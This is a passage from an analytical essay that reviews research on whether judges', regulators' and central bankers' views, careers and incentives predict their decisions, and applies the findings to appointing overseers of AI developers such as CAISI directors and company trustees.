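In *How Will They Vote?*, Cameron and Park (2009) combined the editorials with DW-NOMINATE scores. These scores place American politicians on a left-to-right scale, using the votes of members of Congress and the positions presidents announce on those votes.

Cameron and Park used a nominee's own record if they could, which was the case for eight of the 44 nominations between 1937 and 2006. Five of these nominees had been members of Congress, and three were nominees for chief justice who had already voted on the Court. For nominees who had been federal appeals judges, Cameron and Park inferred a score from the politics of the president who had put them on that court, and sometimes of their home-state senators. For everyone else, they used the score of the president making the nomination. So the second source mostly describes the people who had chosen the nominee,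 and only occasionally the nominee's track record.

Cameron and Park treated the two sources as imperfect measures of the same underlying ideology. They used principal component analysis, which finds the single scale along which several measures vary together most, to extract what the sources had in common. Combining them helped in the case of James Byrnes, a senator whom Roosevelt nominated in 1941. The editorials described him as a moderate who leaned conservative, but his voting record in Congress was fairly liberal. His combined score was that of a moderate who leaned liberal, and he voted that way in his first year as a justice.

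To measure the justices' later conduct, Cameron and Park used Martin-Quinn scores, which estimate each justice's position in each term from who votes with whom. This avoids having to decide which side of every case is the liberal one. The table gives their R², adjusted for the small number of justices:

| Votes averaged over | Nominated 1937 to 1957 | Nominated 1958 to 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.21 | 0.87 |
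| First five years | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| First ten years | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Whole career, if longer than ten years | 0.08 | 0.53 |

In their text, Cameron and Park give a higher five-year figure for the later group, 0.77, which corresponds to an r of about 0.88. By either figure, the later justices were far more predictable, and a statistical test placed the break at 1957. The combined score also predicted votes in economic cases better than the editorials alone did, probably because editorial writers had focused on civil rights while the political records were mainly about economics. Neither measure could predict votes on tax.

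Cameron and Park suspected that later nominees were easier to predict because more of them were already judges. Judges made up 47% of the nominees before 1958 and 78% afterwards. A judge who has ruled on abortion or the death penalty has already done the job in public, whereas a senator or a law professor has done related work. They didn't test this conjecture. More thorough press coverage would also have made the later nominees easier to predict, and the five-year figure for that group rests on only 16 justices.

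If they are right, an appointer should look for people who have already made the same kind of decision. That is difficult when choosing people to oversee AI developers, because few people have voted on whether to release a frontier model.

### Drift

Justices can also change after a forecast has proved correct. Epstein and colleagues studied the 26 justices who had served at least ten terms since 1937. They first had to separate changes in the justices from changes in the cases. A justice who sides with the defendant in nine out of ten cases about police searches one year and in one out of ten the next may not have changed at all, if the police mostly lacked warrants in the first year's cases and mostly had them in the second's. Martin-Quinn scores allow for this by comparing justices who vote on the same cases. But if every justice moved the same way by the same amount, the scores would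 not show it, because the movement would look like a change in the cases. The same method would show no change in a board whose members all became more relaxed about risk together.

Of the 26 justices, 22 moved. Twelve drifted to the left, seven to the right, and three went in both directions at different times. Only Breyer, Frank Murphy, Potter Stewart and Thomas stayed roughly where they began.

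Some of the movement was too small to matter much. Scalia arrived as a conservative and became more of one, which probably changed few of his votes. But Harry Blackmun moved a long way. On the Martin-Quinn scale, where higher numbers are more conservative, the editorials implied a position of 1.69 for him and he started at 1.86, but he averaged -0.19 over the rest of his career. He moved by roughly one standard deviation, which is about 2 across all justices and terms.

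The editorials predicted a justice's positions well in the first term. By the tenth term, the typical error was 37% larger, though the average relation between editorials and votes had hardly changed. A president could still expect nominees who looked conservative to vote more conservatively on average, but could be less confident about any one of them.

An appointer could not reliably correct her forecast by watching a justice's first term. The same four researchers later compared each justice's first term with every term that followed. Again 22 of the 26, though not quite the same 22, differed significantly from their first-term position in more than half of their remaining terms. Eleven became more liberal, nine became more conservative, and two went both ways. The researchers could not predict which way a given justice would go.

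Souter's career illustrates how such a forecast can look right and then go wrong. George H. W. Bush had good reasons to expect conservative votes from him. Civil rights groups testified against his confirmation, and the editorials gave him a score of -0.34, more conservative than two justices Ronald Reagan had appointed, Sandra Day O'Connor and Kennedy. Putting his score into the equation for civil liberties cases gives

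51.59 + 24.68 × (−0.34) ≈ 43% liberal votes

By the end of the 1992 term, after three years on the Court, his actual figure was 48%, which Segal and colleagues reasonably counted as close. But his Martin-Quinn scores had already begun to move left, and they continued to do so in nearly every term. In the 2004 term he sided with the person claiming a civil right in 10 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 12 for John Paul Stevens, the most liberal justice.

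The change affected the law early on. In his second term, Souter joined a 5-4 majority that stopped schools from having clergy lead prayers at graduation. The researchers estimated that a year earlier he would probably have voted to allow the prayer, which might have given the other side the majority.

Nobody has established why justices drift. Epstein and colleagues noted that Warren Burger's most liberal terms coincided with Jimmy Carter's presidency and his most conservative ones with Reagan's. They also listed other proposed explanations, including public opinion, the influence of colleagues and a wish for approval from the New York Times' Supreme Court reporter, but didn't test any of them. The cause matters to an appointer because someone who changes her views to please a new president or a journalist, rather than because she has studied the evidence as her job requires, may also give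 way to an AI developer's chief executive.

They advised presidents who want a lasting influence to give more weight to professional merit, since a nominee's ideology can change but their credentials don't. In the terms used earlier for AI overseers, this means relying more on competence and less on direction. Anthropic's trustees serve for only a year, so an appointer there has more chances than a president to respond to drift, but also more chances to remove a trustee whose views changed only because they learned something.

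### Why judges are easier to predict than most people

Outside the courts, people's attitudes predict their behavior much less well. Segal cites a 1969 review by the psychologist Allan Wicker, which found a typical correlation of about 0.3 between attitudes and behavior, and says later reviews confirmed this finding.

One reason for the difference is that researchers who study the Court measure attitudes and behaviour on the same scale. Editorial writers ask whether a nominee is liberal or conservative, and many of the Court's cases divide liberals from conservatives. When a subject doesn't divide them, as with tax, the advantage of judges' views as a predictor disappears.

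Another reason is that justices vote so often. Suppose that a person's underlying leaning accounts for only a tenth of the variation in single votes, with the details of each case accounting for the rest, and that a predictor has a correlation of 0.85 with the leaning. Its correlation with the average of n votes is then

0.85 × √(n / (n + 9))

That comes to about 0.27 for one vote, 0.62 for ten and 0.81 for a hundred. The figures are made up, but the effect is general, because chance influences on individual votes cancel out in a long average. So the same connection between views and conduct could be about 0.3 in a study of single acts and 0.8 in a study of whole careers. The lower figure is the relevant one for an appointer who is worried about one release decision.

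Justices are also unusually free to do what they think is right. Supporters of the attitudinal model point out that justices don't face elections, rarely want a higher office, choose most of their own cases and have no court above them. Congress can remove them only by impeachment and has never removed one. A vote that angers the president who chose them may end a friendship, but it doesn't affect their salary or position.

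Very few of the votes in these studies were therefore cast under pressure. The studies measure which way judges lean when nobody can easily punish them for it. If members of an AI safety committee had the same protection, a candidate's published views on risk might predict quite well which way she would lean when test results were open to dispute. But those views would not predict whether she would hold to her position under pressure.

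The Court came under serious pressure in 1937, just before the period that the studies of drift cover. It had been striking down parts of the New Deal, and Roosevelt proposed adding a new justice for each one aged seventy or older. Owen Roberts, who had been voting with the New Deal's opponents, joined Roosevelt's four supporters on the Court. His votes alone can't show whether he was responding to the president's threat or had already tired of his old allies' hard line.

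## Promotion, loyalty and the threat of removal

Most appointees have less protection than a Supreme Court justice. A lower-court judge may hope for promotion to a higher court, an elected judge has to satisfy voters, and the head of an agency may work for someone who can dismiss her at any time. Researchers can therefore compare people who have similar views and training but differ in how much others can reward or punish them. Even justices, though, may favour the president who appointed them, although that president can do very little to reward them and cannot punish them.

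### Loyalty without a reward

*Supreme Court Justices' Loyalty to the President* (Epstein and Posner, 2016) uses cases from 1937 to 2014 in which the federal government was on one side to test whether justices vote for the government more often while the president who appointed them is in office. Ideology alone would make Stephen Breyer, whom Bill Clinton appointed, friendlier to Clinton's government than to George W. Bush's. If Breyer was also loyal to Clinton, he should have favoured Clinton's government over Barack Obama's, even though both presidents were Democrats.

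In 29,264 votes, Supreme Court justices sided with the government 66% of the time under the president who appointed them and 60% of the time under other presidents. Epstein and Posner then adjusted for other influences, including the ideological distance between justice and president, the president's popularity, and whether the government had brought the appeal, which matters because the Court usually takes cases to reverse the lower court's decision. After these adjustments, the figures were 66% and 61%. Ideology had a larger effect. Justices whose views were very close to the sitting president's voted for the government about 68% of the time, and those whose views were very distant did so about 49% of the time.

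Comparing only presidents of the same party is a tougher test, and there the two parties' appointees differed. These are the unadjusted shares of votes for the government:

| Justices appointed by | Under the appointing president | Under other presidents of the same party |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 67% | 59% |
| Republicans | 64% | 63% |
| Franklin Roosevelt (eight justices) | 68% | 57% |
| Harry Truman (Tom Clark only) | 64% | 76% |
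| Bill Clinton (two justices) | 66% | 48% |

The Republican difference is small enough to be due to chance. Epstein and Posner suggested that Republican presidents choose people with firmer ideological commitments, which leave less room for loyalty, but they looked for evidence that Republican justices were more ideological and found none. Appointees who were the president's friends did not favour him more than his other appointees did, although only eight friends had served under enough presidents to be compared. Clark had a reputation as Truman's crony, yet he supported Kennedy's and Johnson's governments more often than Truman's.

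There are two reasons to doubt that loyalty explains all of this. First, Roosevelt's appointees cast 3,043 of the 3,700 votes used to calculate the figure for Democratic justices under their own presidents, so the result depends heavily on the New Deal and the Second World War, when the government was bringing unusual cases. Second, Epstein and Posner measured each justice's ideology by a career average, so they could easily miss drift. A justice who starts out close to the president and later moves away will look loyal, even if loyalty never affected her votes. This could explain the result for David Souter, the only Republican appointee who significantly favoured his own president in the same-party test. He drifted to the left, and he voted for the government 68% of the time under the elder Bush and 50% under the younger.

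An appointer who wants an overseer to act as a check on her should still expect anyone she chooses to feel some goodwill towards her. The effect is modest, at about five votes in a hundred, but it remains even when she has almost no favours left to give.

### Auditioning for a higher court

Federal judges below the Supreme Court also serve for life, and a president can't dismiss them or cut their pay, but can promote them. *Are Trump Judges Different?* (Klerman, 2025) tests whether the prospect of promotion affects their votes, using lawsuits against the immigration policies of Donald Trump's second administration. It covers decisions from January to August 2025 on whether to block a policy, and counts each judge's vote as for or against the government.

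On the lower courts, Trump's appointees sided with the government in 58% of votes, compared with 29% for other Republican presidents' appointees and 21% for Democratic presidents' appointees. Klerman then divided Trump's appointees by age. Presidents prefer to promote judges who will serve for decades. Three quarters of the district judges promoted to an appeals court between 2016 and 2025 were 55 or younger, and none was older than 58. Trump's appointees aged 55 or under voted for the government 80% of the time, and his older appointees did so 33% of the time.

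Those percentages represent eight votes out of ten and three out of nine. Klerman reports a p-value of 0.04, meaning a gap at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time if age made no difference. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives about 7%. If one younger judge had voted the other way, the gap would have been 70% to 33%, and few statisticians would have considered that strong evidence that age mattered.

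Among Democratic presidents' appointees, who had no hope of promotion from Trump, the two age groups were only four points apart. That supports the promotion theory, because it suggests that younger judges don't simply favour the government more. But Klerman couldn't check other Republican presidents' appointees, since all those in his data were over 55. Trump's younger appointees may also just be more conservative than his older ones.

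Studies of other subjects give mixed support. Klerman describes a study by Rebecca Brown, Lee Epstein and Mitu Gulati (2025) of gun cases after the Supreme Court strengthened gun rights in 2022. Republican presidents' appointees aged 55 or under voted for gun rights 60% of the time, compared with 29% for older ones, while age made no difference among Democratic presidents' appointees. Stephen Choi, Gulati and Eric Posner (2025) studied religious freedom cases and found no significant difference by age. In those cases, Trump's appointees voted for Christian or Jewish plaintiffs 54% of the time and for Muslim plaintiffs 17% of the time. The corresponding figures for Democratic presidents' appointees were 31% and 44%.

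The religion result doesn't fit the promotion theory well, because religious conservatives are an important part of the Republican coalition and an ambitious judge would have good reason to please them. Perhaps Trump's older appointees already held the views an ambitious judge would want to display. Klerman thinks the gap is larger in immigration cases because Trump and his supporters care so much about them and the press follows them closely, but this explanation, like the one for the religion result, came after the results were known.

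Researchers can test the theory when Trump's younger appointees pass the age at which promotion is likely, or sooner if a president with other priorities takes office. If ambition explains the appointees' votes, they should start ruling against policies like these more often, but if conviction does, their voting should stay the same.

### The ordinary docket and the president's own cases

Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler (2026), in *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?*, looked at published decisions on every subject. Federal appeals courts normally hear cases in panels of three judges and assign the judges more or less at random, so Trump's appointees don't get systematically different cases from their colleagues in the same court and year. From 2017 to 2025 there were 32,771 suitable panels. The table gives the share that reached a conservative result, leaving out panels that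 mixed Trump's appointees with those of other Republican presidents:

| Panel | All Republican appointees chosen by Trump | None chosen by Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 68.6% | 71.6% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 59.8% | 62.1% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 50.3% | 52.8% |

Each additional Republican appointee on a panel made a conservative result about seven percentage points more likely. When Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler compared panels within the same court and year, they detected no difference between the effect of a Trump appointee and that of another Republican president's appointee. With all the panels pooled, they would very probably have detected a difference of two percentage points.

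Trump's appointees did dissent more, especially when they sat with two Democratic appointees. On those panels they dissented in about 8% of cases, compared with about 3% for other Republican appointees. A few frequent dissenters account for much of the gap. It fell by more than half, but didn't disappear, when Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler left out the quarter of judges who dissented most. A dissent can't change the result when the other two judges agree, but presidents and their advisers can read it. Judges may write dissents to get noticed, or because they think the majority is wrong and hope a higher court will agree.

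The New York Times instead examined court rulings on Trump's second-term agenda from 20 January to the end of 2025. According to ABA Journal's *Trump's appellate judge appointees have voted overwhelmingly in his favor*, his appeals court appointees voted to let his policies take effect 133 times and voted against them 12 times. They sided with him 92% of the time, more often than appeals judges appointed by other Republican presidents did.

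Both findings can be right, because challenges to the president's own policies are a small part of an appeals court's work. Suppose they make up 2% of a judge's cases, and she is 40 percentage points more likely than another Republican appointee to side with the president in them. Her overall rate would rise by only 0.8 points, too little for Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler to detect reliably. They also used published opinions, whereas courts sometimes decide whether a policy can take effect for now in short unpublished orders. When the two researchers looked separately at guns, religion and immigration, they generally found Trump's appointees further to the right than other Republican appointees, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

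A candidate's whole record can therefore hide the few decisions an appointer most needs to see. For someone who will oversee an AI developer, those would be the decisions a past employer or patron cared about, even if there were only three.

The count of 133 to 12 could still reflect agreement rather than loyalty or ambition. Trump promised to fill the appeals courts with "my judges", and he may have found people who sincerely think that presidents should have wide powers. His district court appointees have more promotions to hope for than his appeals court appointees, yet they supported him less often, which is some evidence that ambition isn't the whole explanation. But senators have more influence over who becomes a district judge in their own state, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

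### Sentences before an election

Ideally, researchers would separate ambition from conviction by watching the same people as a reward or threat approaches. Research on Pennsylvania's trial judges comes close to this. Ten years after first being elected, the judges face a retention election, in which they have no opponent and voters decide only whether to keep them. In *Accountability and Coercion*, Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon (2004) studied 22,095 criminal sentences from the 1990s to see whether judges became harsher as that vote approached.

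They expected harsher sentences because voters are more likely to notice when a judge is too lenient than when she is too severe. Most people know very little about their local judges, but a newspaper may report that a man who got a light sentence has committed another crime, while few papers report that a prisoner served two years longer than he should have. A judge who wants to keep her job therefore risks less by being too severe.

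Judges gave longer sentences as elections approached. Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, or roughly 30 to 45 days per case on average. Voters didn't have to remove any judges for this to happen, and a judge could have given longer sentences without admitting to herself why they had begun to seem right.

This is better evidence than the age gap in immigration cases, because there are far more decisions and a judge's basic views are unlikely to change as an election approaches. It also suggests that the length of an overseer's term matters. A Pennsylvania judge spends most of a ten-year term far from an election, whereas Anthropic's trustees are never more than twelve months from a decision about whether to keep them. Whether that makes a trustee more cautious or more willing to approve a model depends on which mistakes her fellow trustees,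 and the company they consult, are likely to notice. If they are more likely to notice a costly delay to a safe model than the approval of a dangerous one that happened to do no harm, she has an incentive to approve.

### Who can dismiss the head of an agency

For most of the last century, US law limited the president's power to remove some regulators. The president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this limit in 1935 in Humphrey's Executor, and Congress used similar wording for dozens of other commissions.

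In March 2025, the ABA Journal reports, Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving a cause. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter and overruled Humphrey's Executor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so anyone who uses part of that power must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them. It held that the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court.

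Supporters of the ruling argue that it makes regulators more accountable. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that only removable officials can "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Texas Standard). A protected commissioner may be lazy or wrong for years, and voters can't do anything about it. But a commissioner who could once count on finishing her term must now consider what the president will think of each decision, including those that affect his friends and donors. In Holmström's terms, her career depends more on one person's opinion of her.

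The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in Trump v. Cook, decided the same day, upholding its governors' protections from removal and citing the institution's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow and about Lisa Cook, a governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss without letting her argue her case. She keeps her seat while the litigation continues. Economists had made their best-known case for a strict and protected appointee about central banks, but the Court's reason for protecting the Fed was historical.

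The head of CAISI had no removal protection before the ruling, but the ruling limits Congress's ability to protect a future one. Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a law making CAISI permanent, according to MeriTalk, and such a law could in principle allow its director to be dismissed only for cause. The Court did not settle whether Congress may still protect "inferior officers", who work under the head of a department, and CAISI's director might count as one. But the more power Congress gave CAISI, the weaker the case for protection would become. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, and an agency that could forbid the release of a model would plainly be doing that. A body that could test models and publish the results, but not block a release, might have a better claim to protection.

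The Congressional Research Service lists other tools that Congress still has. Congress can require the Senate to confirm an appointee. On commissions, it can require a quorum or a supermajority so that the president's party can't act alone. It can also set procedures that an agency must follow. For example, a law could require CAISI to publish its test results by a fixed date. A president could still dismiss a director who complied, but the dismissal would be public and the results would come out anyway.

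### CAISI's directors in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but dropped him within days. According to the department's account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), it picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the paperwork for new staff. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

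The Washington Post gave a different reason. According to MeriTalk's summary of its report, Burns had to leave after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes Burns's departure to his Anthropic ties and says he lasted four days.

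The department's statement doesn't contradict the Post's report, since "a different direction" is so vague. Neither account mentions anything Burns did in the job, and he had had little time to do anything. His work at Anthropic would have been on his CV, so the people who vetted him either didn't consider how the White House would react or thought it wouldn't matter.

Fall had far more experience of government. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, and Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, adds that he had held senior research posts in the Navy and spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios, for its *Scoop* on the resignation, that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. But when a department spokesman announced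 Fall as "the next Director" in April, the published statement praised his scientific leadership and did not mention an interim role. The department may have agreed privately with him that the job was temporary. The administration gave no reason for the resignation, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

Arvind Raman then became acting director. He is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University and had taken over the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, three weeks earlier. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but Raman still held both posts in early November. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

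PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, says that the center's officials had also recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The version in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, attributes this to two former officials and adds that the center had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the center no longer published its reports on the safety of AI systems.

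Some critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a test result, but outsiders lose the easiest way to find out when a testing body stops publishing.

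### What this kind of vetting selects for

There is a reasonable argument for turning Burns down. CAISI tests models from Anthropic and its competitors, and a director who had just left Anthropic might own shares in it and would have friends there. An adviser can recuse himself from matters that involve one company, but a director who did so would miss a large part of CAISI's work.

If that was the concern, it should have applied to other developers too. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and none of the reports suggest that anyone objected to that. Five months later, Paul Christiano kept his CAISI post, subject to his recusal, when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He didn't run CAISI, so the cases differ. Even so, Christiano was allowed a current seat on one developer's board with precautions, while Burns's past job at another was reportedly unacceptable. The simplest explanation is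 that the White House cared less about ties to AI developers in general than about ties to a company it was fighting.

A test like that selects mainly for a narrow kind of direction, by screening out people who might sympathise with Anthropic. It doesn't measure how much risk a candidate would accept in a release or how she would read an ambiguous test result. It may also make the government less competent. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so many of the people who know these systems best have worked for one of them, and the companies in favour can change between a candidate's interview and her first day.

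The effect on how firmly a director would resist pressure is harder to predict. Anyone considering the permanent job now knows that the administration can drop a director within a week for something on his CV. People who would refuse to suppress a finding may decide not to apply, leaving more compliant candidates. But a candidate near the end of her career might accept because she doesn't mind being dismissed. Raman is more exposed than either, since he could lose the leadership of the whole institute as well as the center if he quarrels with the White House over a test result.

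## Career background as a predictor: regulators and central bankers

The White House reportedly dropped Collin Burns because he had worked for a company it was fighting. Many people would object to anyone from the industry, because they expect such people to go easy on it. Critics make the same complaint about regulators who come from banking and broadcasting, and call the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it regulates the "revolving door." If the complaint were right, employment history would be a convenient predictor, because an appointer can read it in a few minutes.

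A career in the industry could affect an overseer in at least three ways. She may sympathize with companies because she absorbed her former colleagues' ideas about what is reasonable. She may avoid offending anyone who might offer her an industry job later. Or she may be tougher, because she knows where companies' problems tend to be and because showing she can build a strong case may help her get a well-paid job.

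Researchers can partly tell apart the effects of sympathy for the industry, hope of a job there, and expertise. Sympathetic regulators should favor the whole industry from their first day. Regulators hoping for a job should mostly favor possible employers, especially when those employers are hiring. If expertise matters most, regulators who later leave for the industry should be tougher than those who stay.

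### Patent examiners and their next employers

The best evidence on whether the hope of a later job affects regulators' decisions comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on $160,000. The office's letters about an application name both the examiner and the law firm on the cover page, so the firm knows which examiner rejected the application.

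Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office granted 63% of the applications. Examiners who later joined a firm had granted its applications at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher than those of other firms. The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison, which adjusts for each examiner's overall leniency and each firm's usual success rate. The office assigns applications within a technical field more or less at random, so examiners had little chance to choose strong applications from firms they liked.

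An examiner might still have granted a firm's applications, and later applied to join it, because they admired its work. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this explanation in several ways. Examiners can't know which firm will have a vacancy, so one who wants to work in a particular district has a reason to please several firms there. Examiners favoured other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer by about 5 percentage points. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

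The most persuasive test used the locations of patent examiners' universities. Examiners tended to find jobs near where they had studied, and those who later joined law firms had granted more patents to firms near their old university, while those who stayed at the patent office had not. The examiners had all chosen their universities before seeing any applications, so the quality of a firm's work does not easily explain this pattern.

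The favoured firms' patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had let weak applications through. An unspoken understanding, or a habit among examiners of being nice to people they may need, would produce the same figures without a deal between an examiner and a firm.

### Lawyers who were tougher before they left

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, also leave for better-paid work at law firms. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers counted a lawyer as tough if she won large damages, referred the case for criminal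 prosecution, or charged the chief executive personally.

In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had won more than their colleagues. The two groups didn't differ overall in how often they charged the chief executive or referred cases for prosecution. But lawyers who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Compared with lawyers who joined firms with a middling amount of such work, those who joined firms at the 75th percentile had won 28% more in damages. They had also been about 7% more likely to charge the chief executive, and about 7% more likely to refer the case for prosecution.

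These firms may want people who know how the SEC builds a case, and lawyers would then impress them most by building good cases. The lawyers may also have been more able, though the result held when deHaan and colleagues controlled for experience and an elite legal education. The distinction matters less to someone choosing enforcement lawyers than to an economist, because under either explanation the lawyers heading for the industry were the tougher ones.

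Some results pointed the other way. Among lawyers who later joined the specialist firms, those based in Washington, who had easier access to the SEC's leadership, did worse on some measures. So did those who joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff. Such firms may have been hiring for connections more than for skill.

deHaan and colleagues also tested whether lawyers who had come to the SEC *from* private firms were softer, and found no systematic difference. This is about as direct a test of sympathy from an old job as anyone has made, but it covers only 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case. The study also starts once the SEC has filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to do a future employer a favour could do it much more quietly by never bringing the case, and the SEC doesn't publish data on the companies it investigated and left alone. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*,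 judged the research on departing SEC staff to be inconclusive.

### Why the studies disagree

The patent examiners went easier on the firms that later hired them, while the SEC's lawyers were tougher before they left. What each employer could gain from the regulator's decisions probably explains much of the difference. A patent firm gains directly when an examiner grants its client's application. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC loses a case when an SEC lawyer beats it, but may gain business when she wins large damages from another firm's client. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that the SEC result doesn't concern how lawyers treated particular defendants.

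The SEC lawyers also worked in open court, where future employers could watch them. A patent examiner mostly works out of sight, and her supervisor has little time to check whether she should have granted a patent. When she correctly rejects a weak application, the firm that filed it notices, but outsiders rarely do. If this explanation is right, the same ambitious person might be strict in a job where good work is public and lenient in one where only the affected company sees it.

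Bank regulators seem at first to resemble the SEC's lawyers. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American banking regulators. They found that more staff left for banks when and where enforcement was strict, and more people joined the agencies too. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, they reasoned, fewer staff should have left for banks under strict enforcement. They suggested that people go into regulation partly to learn complicated rules, then sell that knowledge to banks that must follow those rules.

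This evidence is weaker than that from either of the other studies, because the study compares states and years and doesn't observe how particular regulators treated particular banks. A bank that has just received an order from its regulator needs staff who understand it, and may hire former regulators whether or not they were strict. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that distortions could exist at a finer level than they could observe. Under their "schooling" explanation, regulators also have a reason to favour rules that are more complicated than necessary.

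### Old jobs and next jobs

Studies of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, can compare how individual commissioners voted. William Gormley's 1979 study linked a background in broadcasting to support for the industry, though scholars have disagreed about how much it mattered. Jeffrey Cohen's 1986 study, as summarised by Lucca and colleagues, found that commissioners who later took jobs in the industry voted for it more in their final year at the commission. Their backgrounds hadn't changed since their first year, so sympathy from an old job can't easily explain the shift. It resembles the way Pennsylvania's judges gave longer sentences as their elections approached.

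Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, compared how past jobs and hoped-for jobs related to the attitudes of Australian nursing home inspectors. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry had less tough attitudes to enforcement, but they were no more likely than others to identify with the industry or to sympathise with its difficulties in meeting standards. Those two attitudes were more common among inspectors who hoped to work in the industry later.

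Neither the inspectors' attitudes nor their careers did much to explain how strictly they enforced the rules. An appointer who interviewed them and correctly identified those who sympathised with nursing homes would still have learned very little about which of them would enforce the rules. Tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave, so the agency was gradually losing the people it most needed. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it regulates, depends on an inspector's situation and is not a lasting trait that a career history reveals.

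That may go too far for senior appointments. An inspector follows a checklist, but the head of an agency decides what goes on it, so old assumptions can have more influence. Cox and Thomas worry about the heads of the SEC's divisions for a similar reason. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), researchers' verdicts on the revolving door vary with the agency they study. On the whole, though, an overseer's possible next employers deserve more attention from an appointer than her previous ones.

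### Hawks and doves

Central bankers are useful for testing whether career background predicts conduct because they vote repeatedly on the same question, whether to raise or lower interest rates. At the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Open Market Committee votes on rates. Hawks are members who worry most about inflation and want higher rates, and doves are members who worry most about unemployment and want lower ones.

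The political scientist Christopher Adolph compared central bankers' careers with monetary policy across rich democracies in *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013). Those who had worked in private finance tended to accept less inflation than those who had made their careers in government. He thought central bankers had partly absorbed these views during their careers and were partly trying to please possible future employers.

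Adolph found that the people from industry were the strict ones, contrary to the usual complaint about the revolving door. Banks generally dislike inflation because it reduces the real value of the loans they are owed. A banker who brings her old colleagues' opinions to the central bank will therefore look tough on inflation, but she might look soft if the job also included inspecting banks. So an appointer has to ask what a candidate's former employer would want from each kind of decision.

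Experience outside work matters as well. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2021), in *The making of hawks and doves*, studied every member of the Fed's committee since 1951. For each member, they calculated the inflation forecast a person would make by learning from the inflation he or she had lived through. Two members born twenty years apart would therefore get different forecasts at the same meeting, even when looking at the same statistics. These forecasts helped predict how members voted, how hawkish their speeches sounded and what inflation they projected. The average forecast of the members present also helped explain the interest rate the committee chose.

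The finding suggests asking candidates what they have lived through, since an appointer can't do much with a date of birth. Somebody who once watched a company ignore a warning and suffer for it may judge an ambiguous test result differently from somebody whose warnings have all been false alarms, even if both believe they are following the evidence.

FOMC members' reputations were fairly stable. In *Perceived FOMC*, Michael Bordo and Klodiana Istrefi used newspaper reports to classify the members who had served since the 1960s. About 70% kept a reputation as a hawk or a dove throughout. The rest switched sides or never acquired a clear reputation. This looks steadier than the Supreme Court, where most long-serving justices drifted. But a reputation is a much cruder measure than a voting score, and journalists who have called someone a hawk for years may be slow to notice a change.

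Like the justices, committee members cast most of these votes when no one was threatening them, so members with a reputation for steadiness may not stay steady when a president pressures them.

### Arthur Burns and Richard Nixon

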